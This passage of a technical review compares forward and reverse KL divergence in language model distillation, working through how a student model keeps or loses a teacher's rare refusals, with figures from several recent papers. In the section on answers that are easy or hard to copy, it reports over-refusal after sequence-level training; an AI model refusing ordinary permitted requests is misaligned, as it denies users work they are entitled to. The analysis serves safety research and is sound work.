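In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues introduced generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), a method with a token-level objective that lets a developer combine any divergence with any mixture of student-written and fixed text. They tested forward KL, reverse KL and three settings of the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence, using a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77 to 800 million. On a news summarization task, the students' outputs became less diverse as the divergence moved from forward to reverse KL. The mode-seeking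 divergences often gave better summaries when the students sampled at full temperature, but lower temperatures narrowed the gap in quality.

No divergence was best on every task. In their main comparison with older methods, Agarwal and colleagues used a Jensen–Shannon setting close to forward KL for translation and forward KL for the other tasks. Their paper, one of the two that established on-policy distillation for language models, therefore got its main results without reverse KL. They did recommend reverse KL, or a Jensen–Shannon setting close to it, to developers who wanted to add distillation to an existing reinforcement learning setup with few changes.

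### What the picture leaves out

In the Gaussian picture, the student loses a peak because it can represent only one. A language model doesn't have this limit at a single position, because softmax can represent any number of likely tokens. This is Wu and colleagues' main objection. They show that if the student's scores at a position can vary freely, the gradient of either KL with respect to those scores is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. In their toy experiments, students trained with forward and reverse KL both matched the teacher's distribution, whatever its shape, after 200 passes through the data.

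ICLR Blogposts' *On LLM Knowledge Distillation* makes the same point using a student that is a mixture of two Gaussians instead of one. This student recovers both of the teacher's peaks under either divergence, after around 100 training steps with forward KL and 350 with reverse KL.

Every divergence in the table, including the two KLs, is zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly. A student that has dropped a refusal the teacher gives 1 percent of the time could therefore still lower its reverse KL by 0.0101 by restoring it. The penalty is small enough to permit the omission, but some other factor must cause it.

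Wu and colleagues go further and conclude that mode-seeking does not occur in language model distillation, which is more than their evidence supports. Their proof treats each position separately, but a real student uses the same weights at every position and for every prompt, so improving one prediction can worsen another. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) objects that the two KLs are equivalent only with enough student capacity and exact optimization, conditions that rarely hold for large models. Wu and colleagues also say that developers seldom train for long enough to reach the match. In their experiments with a 120-million-parameter student, forward KL scored higher than reverse KL on one test set (23.5 against 22.6) and lower on another (16.6 against 17.9). Those scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, so they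 don't show whether the student keeps minority refusals.

Zucchet and Linderman also regard the Gaussian picture as an imperfect proxy, and they replace it with a small model that has a vocabulary of 64 tokens. Like a language model, it must produce the right distribution in many contexts with one set of weights. With few contexts, the student nearly matches its teacher, and the choice of divergence hardly affects how spread out its predictions are. The choice begins to matter when there are more contexts than the weights can fit.

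They also show that forward and reverse KL push a student in nearly the same direction once it is close to its teacher, but the student must be close on the rare answer too. If the teacher gives a refusal 1 percent probability and the student gives it 0.5 percent, forward KL (0.0019) and reverse KL (0.0015) are still similar. If the student's probability falls to one in a million, forward KL is about eight times reverse KL, even though the probability has dropped only another half a percentage point.

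The picture is less reliable when developers add a reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* examines training that maximizes a reward while a KL penalty holds the model near its starting point. In this kind of training, the penalty helps determine the target distribution as well as how the model reaches it. When the penalty is weak and correct answers earn equal rewards, both directions of KL tend to define a target that is already concentrated, so a student that lost variety would only be matching its target.

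In distillation without a reward, the student is trained to match the teacher's distribution, which includes the minority refusal. Whether the student keeps that refusal depends on how much accuracy it would lose elsewhere by keeping it, and on whether training gets far enough to restore the refusal if the student drops it.

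## When a student cannot match its teacher

The second premise is that real students end up far enough from their teachers for the choice of divergence to matter. Both KLs reach their optimum when the student copies the teacher exactly, and their gradients show why they behave alike near that point. Write p for the teacher's probability of a token and q for the student's. Wu and colleagues derive how each loss changes as the student's logit for that token rises:

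- forward KL: q − p
- reverse KL: q × [ln(q/p) − reverse KL]

If q is 1 percent larger than p, the first expression equals 0.01p. The second is also about 0.01p if the other tokens match about as closely, because ln(q/p) is about 0.01 and the reverse KL term is then negligible. Zucchet and Linderman note that this approximation can fail for rare tokens even when the average divergence is low.

The divergence can therefore matter when the student lacks the capacity to copy the teacher, starts far from it, or stops training early. Experiments suggest that all three occur. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) distilled a model with 1.82 billion parameters into one with 546 million. The student's cross-entropy, which measures how poorly it predicts real text, was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. The two students clearly learned different distributions, although cross-entropy favors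 forward KL because both penalize a student for assigning too little probability to text it should predict.

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a student that started far from its teacher by teaching a 3-billion-parameter model news facts it did not know. Its final accuracy was 38 percent with forward KL and 11 percent with reverse KL. The gap was smaller on a tool-use task, where the model began at 34 percent and reached 66 percent with forward KL and 56 percent with reverse KL. Early stopping may also matter, because Wu and colleagues needed more than 50 passes through the data for the two divergences to converge in toy experiments but trained their language models for only 10 or 20.

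### One refusal rate for every prompt

A student that cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones has to refuse every prompt at the same rate. Its teacher might refuse 0.1 percent of harmless prompts and 99 percent of harmful ones, with harmful prompts making up 1 percent of the total.

Setting the derivative of the average forward KL to zero gives the average of the teacher's refusal rates:

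0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0109, or 1.09 percent

The same step for reverse KL gives the average of the log-odds, ln[rate/(1 − rate)]:

0.99 × (−6.91) + 0.01 × 4.60 ≈ −6.79, which corresponds to a rate of 0.11 percent

In 100,000 requests, the numbers of refusals would be:

| | Of 99,000 harmless requests | Of 1,000 harmful requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 99 | 990 | 1,089 |
| Forward KL student | 1,078 | 11 | 1,089 |
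| Reverse KL student | 111 | 1 | 112 |

A student trained with forward KL refuses as often as its teacher, but nearly all of its refusals are to harmless requests. A student trained with reverse KL refuses only about a tenth as often as the teacher. Both answer almost every harmful request because they can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If they could, both would copy the teacher.

The mix of training prompts matters more here than the divergence. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the student would refuse 50 percent of the time under forward KL and 24 percent under reverse KL. If the teacher refused harmful requests 99.99 percent of the time instead of 99 percent, the student's refusal rate would rise to 76 percent under reverse KL but stay at about 50 percent under forward KL. Under reverse KL, the student averages the teacher's log-odds, which have no upper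 limit, so refusals the teacher is almost certain to make get extra weight.

Real students can recognize most harmful requests. The example applies to those that a small student confuses with harmless ones, perhaps because of unusual wording.

### Answers that are easy or hard to copy

A student might recognize a request perfectly well and still be better at imitating some answers than others. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives an exact result for a teacher whose outputs fall into separate groups and a student that can produce only one group. The reverse KL is then

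−ln(teacher's share of the group) + misfit within the group

If the student can imitate every group equally well, it does best to choose the largest, as in Minka's Gaussian example.

We can extend this to a student that produces all the groups, in any proportions, but imitates some of them imperfectly. Minimizing reverse KL makes the student's share of each group proportional to

teacher's share × e^(−misfit)

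Forward KL is lowest when the student gives each group of responses the same total probability as the teacher does, however poorly it imitates the responses within each group. Forward KL would therefore preserve a 5 percent refusal rate on a given prompt, while reverse KL could raise or lower it.

Minimizing reverse KL over whole responses could raise the refusal rate. Refusals are short and formulaic, so a small student may copy them almost perfectly while its long, helpful answers differ slightly from the teacher's at each token. If that difference averaged 0.025 per token over 200 tokens, the misfit would be 5, and the student with the lowest reverse KL would refuse 89 percent of the time instead of the teacher's 5 percent. This might help explain the over-refusal that Strauss and colleagues found after sequence-level training.

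At a single position, the usual token tends to gain probability. It is a group of one, so all the misfit lies among the alternatives. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* shows from the gradient that as long as the alternatives are mismatched, reverse KL keeps pushing up the usual token's score, even after that token's probability equals the teacher's. If the teacher gives the usual token 95 percent and the misfit among the alternatives stays at 0.5, the student's optimum for that token is 96.9 percent. The alternatives, which could include the opening of an occasional refusal, shrink from 5 percent to 3.1 percent.

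The paper's language-model experiments fit this account. Students trained with reverse KL had an average confidence of 0.91, compared with 0.75 for students trained with forward KL, and were more confident than their teacher. The share of distinct word pairs in their output was 0.60, compared with 0.755 under forward KL. A second diversity measure, which compares a model's outputs with one another, was nearly the same for both groups.

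### What the divergence does to entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It equals the average of −ln(probability) over a model's own choices and is zero when the model is certain. Zucchet and Linderman give the most complete account of how distillation changes entropy.

The toy model has a vocabulary of 64 tokens. Each context has a fixed random list of 128 numbers, which the student turns into token scores using weights shared across all contexts. The teacher has a different random distribution for each context, spread over the equivalent of 1 to 16 tokens. The default setup has 2,048 contexts, too many for the student's roughly 8,000 weights to fit exactly. Training runs for 40,000 steps, so any remaining mismatch mostly reflects the student's limited capacity.

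For forward KL, they prove an identity that holds once training has settled:

average student entropy = average teacher entropy + average remaining forward KL

The proof starts from the fact that, at an optimum, increasing all the student's logits by the same small percentage cannot improve the loss. The average logit must therefore be the same whether the tokens come from the teacher or the student. A token's log probability is its logit minus a constant for that context, so the student's average log probability must also be the same for both sources of tokens. This means the student's entropy equals its cross-entropy with the teacher, which is the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL. A forward KL student that cannot match its teacher is therefore always less certain than the teacher on average.

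Ordinary pretraining also minimizes forward KL, with the source of the training text as an implicit teacher. Zucchet and Linderman tested whether entropy equals cross-entropy in two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, and found that the two closely matched on the data each model had last trained on. Pretrained models thus tend to put too much probability on unlikely continuations.

Reverse KL has no such identity. In the toy model it usually makes the student more certain than the teacher, but the effect reverses when there are too many contexts to fit or the teacher's distributions are too spread out. We can see why by splitting the loss in two:

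reverse KL = average of −ln(teacher probability) over the student's choices − student entropy

The first part of the reverse KL penalizes the student for choosing tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. As the teacher's distribution flattens, this penalty becomes about the same for every token, so the second part, which rewards the student for spreading its probability across tokens, has more influence. Zucchet and Linderman prove that forward and reverse KL have the same best student when the teacher is nearly uniform. They saw no such reversal on average in their language-model experiments, though they expect it in some contexts.

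They also trained the toy student with Jensen–Shannon divergences, which can be set anywhere between forward and reverse KL. Early in training, entropy fell smoothly as the setting moved toward reverse KL, but at convergence it dropped abruptly at a certain setting. A small change to the setting could therefore have a large effect in a long run.

Entropy measures spread, so a developer can't use it to identify which behavior a student has lost. In the example with one refusal rate, the reverse KL and forward KL students have both lost nearly all of their refusals of harmful requests. The reverse KL student's average entropy is 0.0087, almost the same as the teacher's 0.0084, while the forward KL student's is 0.060, about seven times the teacher's.

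### Separating the divergence from on-policy sampling

On-policy distillation usually combines reverse KL with text written by the student, and either could cause a loss of variety. To separate their effects, Zucchet and Linderman distilled each of three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems. For each teacher, they tried forward and reverse KL on both student-written and teacher-written text, for twelve runs in total.

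Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both kinds of text. Training on the student's own text (on-policy) gave slightly higher entropy than off-policy training, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect. So the lower entropy of on-policy distillation comes from reverse KL, and training on the student's own text partly offsets the drop. Teacher size had little effect. Each run used a single random seed, but the pattern was consistent.

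*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) had already reported a similar comparison with the two larger teachers, with training curves averaged over three runs. Across all settings, reverse KL raised average accuracy by 2.45 percentage points. When the student trained on responses of up to 4,096 tokens, however, reverse KL brought its entropy close to zero, and its responses often grew toward the length limit. In that setting, reverse KL also made the student less likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. This is the most direct sign in these experiments that students lost useful minority answers, though the answers were solutions to mathematics problems.

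The loss of entropy can compound in self-distillation, where the teacher is the student with extra information in its prompt. Zucchet and Linderman trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions. The teacher was a copy of the model that was also given a successful answer. This made the teacher more certain, the student became more certain by imitating it, and the next teacher, built from that student, was more certain still. With reverse KL, entropy collapsed. It also collapsed with a divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL when the teacher was always the latest version of the student. A teacher that averaged recent versions of the student changed more slowly and prevented this.

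A similar cycle might affect refusals when the extra help is a set of safety instructions. If those instructions make the teacher refuse more firmly, the cycle could reinforce refusals, so a collapse in entropy would not necessarily make a model less safe.

### The head and the tail of the distribution

Wu and colleagues argue that the real difference between forward and reverse KL is the order in which the student fits the head of the teacher's distribution (its most likely tokens) and the tail (the rest). Forward KL weights each term by the teacher's probability, so large probabilities dominate the loss and the student fits the head first. Reverse KL is largest where the student gives a token much more probability than the teacher does, which happens most easily in the tail. In the early passes of their toy runs, the student fitted the head better with forward KL and the tail better with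 reverse KL.

Fitting the tail first mostly means removing excess probability from unlikely tokens. It does little for refusals that the student gives too rarely, because reverse KL barely raises the probability of an answer the student almost never gives.

Their language-model results give little sign of mode-seeking. They had GPT-4 rate the diversity of five answers that a 1.1-billion-parameter student gave to the same question. The student scored 5.30 out of 10 when trained with reverse KL and 5.23 with forward KL. The questions were ordinary ones, however, and a sample of five answers would usually miss a refusal that occurs 1 percent of the time.

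Later work has kept the observation about early training but mostly rejected the broader claim that mode-seeking doesn't happen. *ARKD* (2026) uses the head and tail distinction to justify adjusting the mix of forward and reverse KL during training, and *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) adds forward KL where the teacher is uncertain. Song and Zheng treat the distinction as qualifying the usual picture rather than replacing it. Zucchet and Linderman, as well as Zhao and colleagues, measured falls in entropy that are hard to reconcile with the broader claim, at least for training runs of realistic length.

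The distinction between head and tail also seems to be a poor guide to which divergence scores better. Wu and colleagues proposed a method that gives forward KL more weight when the student's errors are mainly in the head, and it beat both KLs in their tests. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* tested the method on three other pairs of models, and it scored below plain reverse KL on all three. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, found that reverse KL did better at a temperature of 1, but forward KL did better at higher temperatures, which flatten the distributions. A benchmark win for either KL may therefore depend on temperature, which many comparisons leave out.

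### Several teachers

A student with unlimited capacity can still fail to match its teachers if they disagree. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, work out the best possible student when training minimizes its average divergence from several teachers. For each prompt, they prove:

- Under forward KL, the best student is the weighted average of the teachers' distributions over whole responses.
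- Under reverse KL, it is their weighted geometric mean, rescaled to add up to one. This amounts to averaging log probabilities.

A teacher's weight on a prompt is the fraction of the prompt's occurrences in training that are paired with that teacher. When the only outcomes are refusing and complying, these are the averages of rates and log-odds from the example with one refusal rate, taken over teachers instead of prompts.

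If harmful prompts go only to a safety teacher, the best student copies that teacher on them under either divergence. Conflict arises when other teachers see the same prompts, as a coding teacher might with a request for malware. Suppose the safety teacher refuses this request 99.9 percent of the time and the two teachers have equal weight. If the coding teacher refuses 1 percent of the time, the best student refuses about 50 percent of the time under forward KL and 76 percent under reverse KL. If the coding teacher refuses only once in a million times, the best student still refuses about 50 percent of the time under forward KL but only 3 percent under reverse KL, because reverse KL favors the more certain teacher.

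Di and colleagues prove general versions of both results. In one of their examples, an expert with 90 percent of the weight gives the correct response 99 percent of the time, and the other teacher chooses at random among ten responses. The best student is correct about 98 percent of the time under reverse KL and 90 percent under forward KL. Reverse KL thus preserves the behavior of a confident safety teacher when it is combined with teachers that choose at random. But a teacher that gives the correct response a low enough probability can drive the student's probability of that response toward zero under reverse KL, however small that teacher's weight. Under forward KL, the student's probability of a correct response never falls below the expert's probability times the expert's weight. In practice, giving the other teacher a small weight offers a lot of protection under reverse KL. If the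 safety teacher had 90 percent of the weight in the malware example, the student would refuse about 99 percent of the time, even with a coding teacher that refused once in a million times.

Developers sometimes add a penalty for moving the student away from its starting model, and Di and colleagues treat that starting model as one more teacher. If it refuses firmly, the penalty could protect the student's refusals even when none of the new teachers specializes in safety.

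Longer responses can also make the student more likely to start with the wrong token. The geometric mean is taken over whole responses, so the best first token depends on everything that could follow it. Di and colleagues show that mixing in a teacher that chooses at random favors openings with many possible continuations. In their example, an expert with 90 percent of the weight chooses the correct first token 99 percent of the time and then continues predictably, whereas any continuation could follow the wrong token. The student starts correctly 98 percent of the time when responses are one token long, about 84 percent of the time at 40 tokens, and less than half the time from about 68 tokens.

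Refusals are predictable once they begin, while helpful answers vary, so this effect would favor complying. It would be weaker with real teachers, whose choices aren't random. Most token-level training also doesn't account for how a token affects later ones, as Zucchet and Linderman note, so the risk applies mainly to sequence-level objectives.

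## How training reaches behavior the student seldom shows

A student with enough capacity to copy its teacher may still fail to, because training changes it in small steps and can end before the copy is complete. Progress is especially slow on responses the student almost never gives, and how slow depends on the choice of divergence.

### How strongly each loss corrects a rare token

Suppose the teacher gives a token probability p, the student gives it probability q, and the student has probability r of writing the text that comes before it. One step of gradient descent changes the token's logit by the learning rate times an amount that Strauss and colleagues derive for each divergence:

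- forward KL: r × (p − q)
- reverse KL: r × q × [ln(p/q) + KL(student‖teacher)]

These gradients match those that Wu and colleagues gave, apart from the factor r and the reversed sign. The extra factor q makes the reverse KL correction tiny for a token the student rarely produces. The logarithm in the brackets grows as q shrinks, but far too slowly to compensate. Dividing q by 1,000 adds only 6.9 to it.

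The table shows the correction to a refusal at the first token of a response, where r is 1, assuming that refusing and complying are the only options.

| Student refuses | Teacher refuses 99%: forward KL | Teacher refuses 99%: reverse KL | Teacher refuses 5%: forward KL | Teacher refuses 5%: reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.98 | 0.091 | 0.040 | 0.016 |
| 0.1% of the time | 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.049 | 0.0040 |
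| Once in a million | 0.99 | 0.000018 | 0.050 | 0.000011 |

If the teacher refuses 5 percent of the time and the student 1 percent, forward KL corrects the student about two and a half times as strongly as reverse KL. If the student refuses once in a million times and the teacher's rate is unchanged, the ratio is about 4,600. A student that has partly lost a refusal the teacher gives only a minority of the time can therefore recover it under either divergence, but the correction from reverse KL weakens as the student's refusals become rarer. Updates from other prompts could make those refusals so rare that reverse KL barely increases them.

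A confident student can get a weak correction on every token at once. Strauss and colleagues prove that the absolute values of the forward KL gradient at a position, summed over all tokens, equal 2r times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. This total gradient therefore shrinks to zero only as the student approaches the teacher. Reverse KL does not guarantee this. If a student gives 99.9 percent to an answer that the teacher gives 0.1 percent, the total variation distance is 0.998, close to its maximum of 1. At r = 1, the total gradient is about 2.0 under forward KL, 0.028 under reverse KL and 0.007 under the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Jensen–Shannon gradient has the same form as the reverse KL gradient, but with the average of teacher and student in place of the teacher.

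### How many steps a rare token needs

A small gradient does not by itself prove that learning is slow. Each step under reverse KL raises q a little, which strengthens the next step, so growth could in principle take off quickly. Strauss and colleagues' Theorem 2 addresses this by counting the steps needed to bring a token close to the teacher's probability. Let q₀ be the student's starting probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For small enough q₀, the number of steps is

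- **forward KL, or an equal mix of forward and reverse KL:** at most proportional to ln(1/q₀)
- **reverse KL, or Jensen–Shannon:** at least proportional to q₀^(−a) / ln(1/q₀), where a = 1/(1 + ln(V − 1))

Training time grows with the logarithm of 1/q₀ under forward KL, but as a power of 1/q₀, apart from a logarithmic factor, under reverse KL. The equal mix is fast because it always includes half of the forward KL gradient. Jensen–Shannon has no such term, and the factor q multiplies its whole gradient.

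The gap is easiest to see with a vocabulary of two tokens, one for refusing and one for complying, where the power a equals 1. In this example, the teacher refuses 99 percent of the time and the learning rate is 1. A student that starts out refusing one time in a thousand needs 4 steps under forward KL to refuse at least half the time, and about 50 under reverse KL. A student that starts out refusing one time in a million needs 8 steps under forward KL and about 29,000 under reverse KL.

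For a real vocabulary, the theorem is much weaker. With 150,000 tokens, a is about 0.077, so making the token ten times rarer raises the power term by only about 20 percent. The proof's exact condition also requires the starting probability q₀ to be below roughly 10⁻¹⁴³ at that size, even in the most favorable case. This is far below any probability that matters in practice. Real students might still learn the token slowly from more ordinary starting probabilities, but establishing that would take experiments.

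The theorem also assumes that training can adjust every logit freely. In a real model, updates from other prompts also move those logits. This could speed up the recovery of a lost refusal, or hinder it if most prompts call for compliance. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge this gap and test the prediction on actual language models.

### New Python functions and familiar mathematics

Their main check used knowledge that the student could not have had. The student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, came out in September 2024, and they collected 96 Python functions and other programming interfaces that 14 software libraries first released between October 2024 and April 2025. For each one they prepared five short programs that stopped just before its name, for 480 prompts in all. The teacher, Qwen3-8B-Base, received extra training on the same prompts and then gave the right name 94 percent of the time.

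The researchers trained the student on its own completions for 900 steps and looked at the 93 prompts where it had initially given the first token of the right name a probability of 0.001 or less. The student quickly caught up with the teacher when trained with forward KL or the equal mix. It was substantially slower with reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon, even at raising the probability of that first token.

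Two details make this good evidence for the effect of the divergence. The researchers computed every divergence over the full vocabulary, so the right token contributed to the loss even if the student never sampled it. They also used AdamW, which scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients and so should partly compensate for small gradients. However, they measured success on the training prompts, so the result shows how fast the student learns particular answers, not how well it generalizes.

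Mathematics gave the opposite ranking. Strauss and colleagues trained two small students on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, using teachers with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on 500 test problems was:

| Student | Divergence | 4B teacher | 8B teacher | 14B teacher | 32B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Forward KL | 49.9% | 49.6% | 48.8% | 47.5% |
| 0.6B | Reverse KL | 51.6% | 51.6% | 51.8% | 51.5% |
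| 1.7B | Forward KL | 66.9% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| 1.7B | Reverse KL | 67.5% | 67.6% | 68.2% | 67.0% |

Reverse KL's lead over forward KL grew with bigger teachers, from 1.7 to 4.0 points for the smaller student and from 0.6 to 2.3 points for the larger one. This was mostly because forward KL did worse with bigger teachers, even though the two biggest were the most accurate.

Before distillation, the students answered only 13 and 23 percent of the test problems correctly on average, but they solved 53 and 70 percent at least once in eight attempts. Strauss and colleagues examined which token gained the most probability at each of 1,800 positions. Under reverse KL, it was usually one to which the student already gave a high probability. Under forward KL, it often started with a low probability, especially with the larger teacher. They suggest that forward KL pushes a small student to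 imitate reasoning it cannot carry out, while reverse KL makes it more reliable at solutions it can already produce.

The same tendency could therefore help with mathematics and hurt a rare safety behavior. A developer who chose a divergence by its mathematics scores would probably choose reverse KL, and those scores would not show whether the student had learned responses it seldom gave.

The code experiment tested only function names, so applying its result to refusals is an inference. The inference is most plausible for a student that almost never refuses, such as a base model or one whose earlier fine-tuning removed its refusals. A student with ordinary safety training starts much closer to its teacher. In Strauss and colleagues' safety experiment, the student initially refused more harmless requests than the teacher, and token-level training moved its refusal rates toward the teacher's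 under all three divergences. The code teacher also gave the right answer nearly every time, so the experiment tested a behavior that was rare in the student but common in the teacher. If the teacher gives a refusal only 5 percent probability, the formulas predict a weaker correction under forward KL too, because p − q cannot exceed 5 percent.

### Behavior that never turns up in the samples

The factor r appears in both formulas. On-policy training can correct a student only at positions that the student reaches, whichever divergence it uses.

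If a student shows some behavior once in a thousand responses, eight responses to the same prompt have about a 0.8 percent chance (1 − 0.999⁸) of including it. A developer would need about 3,000 responses for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Research runs can be too short to show such behavior when few prompts call for it. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (Huang and Wei, 2026) trained for 300 steps with 72 prompts per step and four responses per prompt, or 86,400 responses. If one prompt in a hundred were a borderline request, and the student refused such requests once in a thousand times, a run of that size would contain less than one such refusal on average.

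How much this matters depends on where in the response the behavior starts. Every response has a first token, so a loss computed over the full vocabulary always compares the student's and teacher's probabilities of opening with "I" or "Sorry", even if the student always complies. The rest of the refusal gets no training until the student samples such an opening, but a model that has begun to refuse usually continues without that training. Cautious behaviors that start later, such as an agent asking permission to delete files, are more at risk of being lost.

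The sampling problem becomes more severe when the teacher scores only the token that the student wrote, as in Motif 3. In this version of reverse KL, training computes

A = ln(teacher's probability of the sampled token ÷ student's probability of it)

and raises the sampled token's logit if A is positive or lowers it if A is negative. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation*, work out what happens to the tokens that the student did not sample. When training penalizes the sampled token, the logit of every other token rises by −A times the student's current probability of that token. The penalty frees up probability, but the tokens that the student already favors receive most of it. An alternative with a probability near zero gains almost nothing, even if it is the teacher's first choice. Jia and colleagues call this an "exploration black hole".

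When the teacher refuses only a minority of the time, the student's compliant responses provide almost no signal to refuse more. Suppose the teacher refuses 5 percent of the time and the student 0.1 percent. When the student complies, A is only −0.05, because the teacher usually complies too, and the refusal's logit rises by 0.00005 times the learning rate. When the student refuses, the logit rises by 3.9 times the learning rate. The average over many responses is 0.0040, the same as the full reverse KL figure in the table of corrections. But about 99 percent of that average comes from the one response in a thousand that refuses, and a short training run may not include any refusals. If one does occur, limits on very large updates, a common safeguard against instability, could reduce its effect.

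When the teacher refuses 99 percent of the time, the sampled token is more informative. A student that complies gets a strong penalty, and about 40 percent of the average correction comes from such penalties, without the student having to refuse.

Experiments by Jia and colleagues suggest that sampled-token distillation is less effective when the student starts out weak. They gave an 8-billion-parameter base model a supervised warm-up, then distilled a 32-billion-parameter teacher into it. With the longer warm-up, sampled-token distillation raised the student's average accuracy on three competition mathematics tests from 45.9 to 49.3 percent. With the shorter warm-up, it lowered accuracy from 36.5 to 34.8 percent. Forward KL on the teacher's most probable tokens raised the weaker student to 40.9 percent, but this method changes both the divergence and the number of tokens scored, so the comparison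 doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Using sampled tokens instead of the exact reverse KL may do little harm when the right token is already common. In a toy task where a student chose left or right at each of 15 steps, starting from roughly even odds, Strauss and colleagues got similar results with both methods.

### Keeping only the top tokens

Comparing full distributions takes a lot of computation when a vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so many developers compare only the k tokens with the highest probability under the teacher and treat the rest as the tail. If k is 16, any token with a probability above 1/16 is included, but the first token of a refusal that the teacher gives 1 percent of the time might not be, particularly if that 1 percent is split among several possible openings.

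A developer can discard the tail from the loss, renormalize the top probabilities so that they add up to one, or pool the tail into a single extra category. Huang and Wei compared all three with reverse KL and k = 16, distilling OpenThinker3-7B into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Treatment of the tail | What the loss controls | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | Top tokens only, with a wrong target for them | 3.35% |
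| Renormalize | Relative probabilities of the top tokens | 68.78% |
| Pool | Each top token and the total for the tail | 77.88% |

Scoring only the sampled token gave 74.60 percent, so discarding or renormalizing the tail did worse than using a single token per position.

Discarding the tail fails because the sum over the remaining top tokens is no longer a divergence. Each top token contributes q ln(q/p), where q is the student's probability and p is the teacher's. This term is lowest when ln(q/p) + 1 = 0, or q = p/e. The student therefore minimizes the loss by cutting every top token to about 37 percent of the teacher's probability and moving the rest into the tail, which ends up with at least 63 percent of the total. In Huang and Wei's run, the tail passed 90 percent within 50 steps.

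Forward KL has the opposite problem when it is computed over the top tokens alone. If the loss is the sum of p ln(p/q) over those tokens, the student minimizes it by giving them all of its probability. The probability of a refusal's opening token would then shrink toward zero if that token fell outside the top k, even though developers choose forward KL for its coverage.

**Renormalizing** gives the tail no gradient. The corrections to the top tokens' logits add up to zero, so nothing in the loss directly reduces the tail if it becomes too large. In Huang and Wei's experiment, the tail grew to about 60 percent of the student's probability. It did not grow this way when student and teacher were closer in ability, and the effect weakened as k increased. Such growth would probably make a refusal opening in the tail more likely, but it would do the same for every other unlikely token, so it would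 do little to preserve the teacher's behavior.

**Pooling** fixes the total and brings the student much closer to its teacher, but it does not distinguish one tail token from another. Huang and Wei show that

full reverse KL = pooled loss + (student's tail total) × KL(student's tail‖teacher's tail)

where the last term compares the two tails after rescaling each to add up to one. Suppose that the teacher's tail holds 1 percent of the probability, half of it on the opening of a refusal. A student that moves that half to other tail tokens, in proportion to their existing probabilities, has a pooled loss of zero if everything else matches. The full reverse KL would be 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007. Micius-Flash also pools the tail, so its loss has the same blind spot.

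Mathematics scores change little with how training treats the tail. In another of Huang and Wei's experiments, pooling with only two top tokens averaged 30.4 percent accuracy, compared with 30.9 percent for 32 tokens. They also tested a correction that uses the student's sampled token whenever it falls in the tail, which recovers the full reverse KL on average. It raised average mathematics accuracy by 0.8 points for one pair of models and 0.03 for another. For a refusal, this correction still depends on the student sampling the right opening. As Song and Zheng note about a similar method, the average recovery is guaranteed only when samples come from the student's full distribution. If a developer cuts off unlikely tokens while generating the training responses, the correction can't be applied to those tokens.

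Some developers compare the models on the student's top tokens instead of the teacher's. Huang and Wei found that this prevented the tail from growing but slightly lowered accuracy, and responses soon reached the maximum length. Using the student's top tokens would also be a poor way to recover a lost refusal, because the comparison leaves out an opening that the student almost never produces.

### Text from a teacher with its tail cut off

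In off-policy training, the student doesn't have to produce a rare response to learn from it, because the teacher can generate it instead. But developers often generate the teacher's text with settings that suppress unlikely tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a threshold p, such as 0.95.

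If a teacher puts 97 percent of its probability on a few openings that comply and 3 percent on a less likely one that refuses, top-p sampling at 0.95 removes the refusal, regardless of the number of samples. Greedy decoding would remove the refusal even at 49 percent if a single complying opening had the other 51 percent. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 has a milder effect, changing a split of 95 and 5 percent between two openings to about 98.5 and 1.5 percent.

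Training a student only on this text does not push it to keep the refusal. Forward KL's unlimited penalty applies only when the student misses outputs that the distribution behind the training examples can produce, and here that distribution gives the refusal zero probability. If the developer also saved the teacher's untruncated probabilities, the student could learn how often to begin a refusal, but the training data would contain no examples of how the teacher continues one.

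The same settings can also make the training data safer. If the teacher refuses a harmful request 97 percent of the time, top-p sampling can remove the 3 percent of responses that comply, so the student trains only on refusals.

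## Distilling from a teacher that usually refuses

If a teacher refuses a request 99 percent of the time, a student that learns only the teacher's most common response will always refuse it, making the student safer than the teacher on that request. Reverse KL also heavily penalizes a student for complying more often than its teacher, so mode-seeking distillation should strengthen refusals of such requests.

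### Two methods that rely on mode-seeking

In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a model to follow a written safety policy that won't be in its prompt when it is used. A strong language model first writes requests that would violate the policy. The teacher is a copy of the model with the policy in its prompt, while the student gets only the request. Training lowers the reverse KL between them at each token of the student's response. Wu, Fang and colleagues argue that reverse KL is suitable because the student needs to avoid responses that break the policy, not cover every plausible teacher response.

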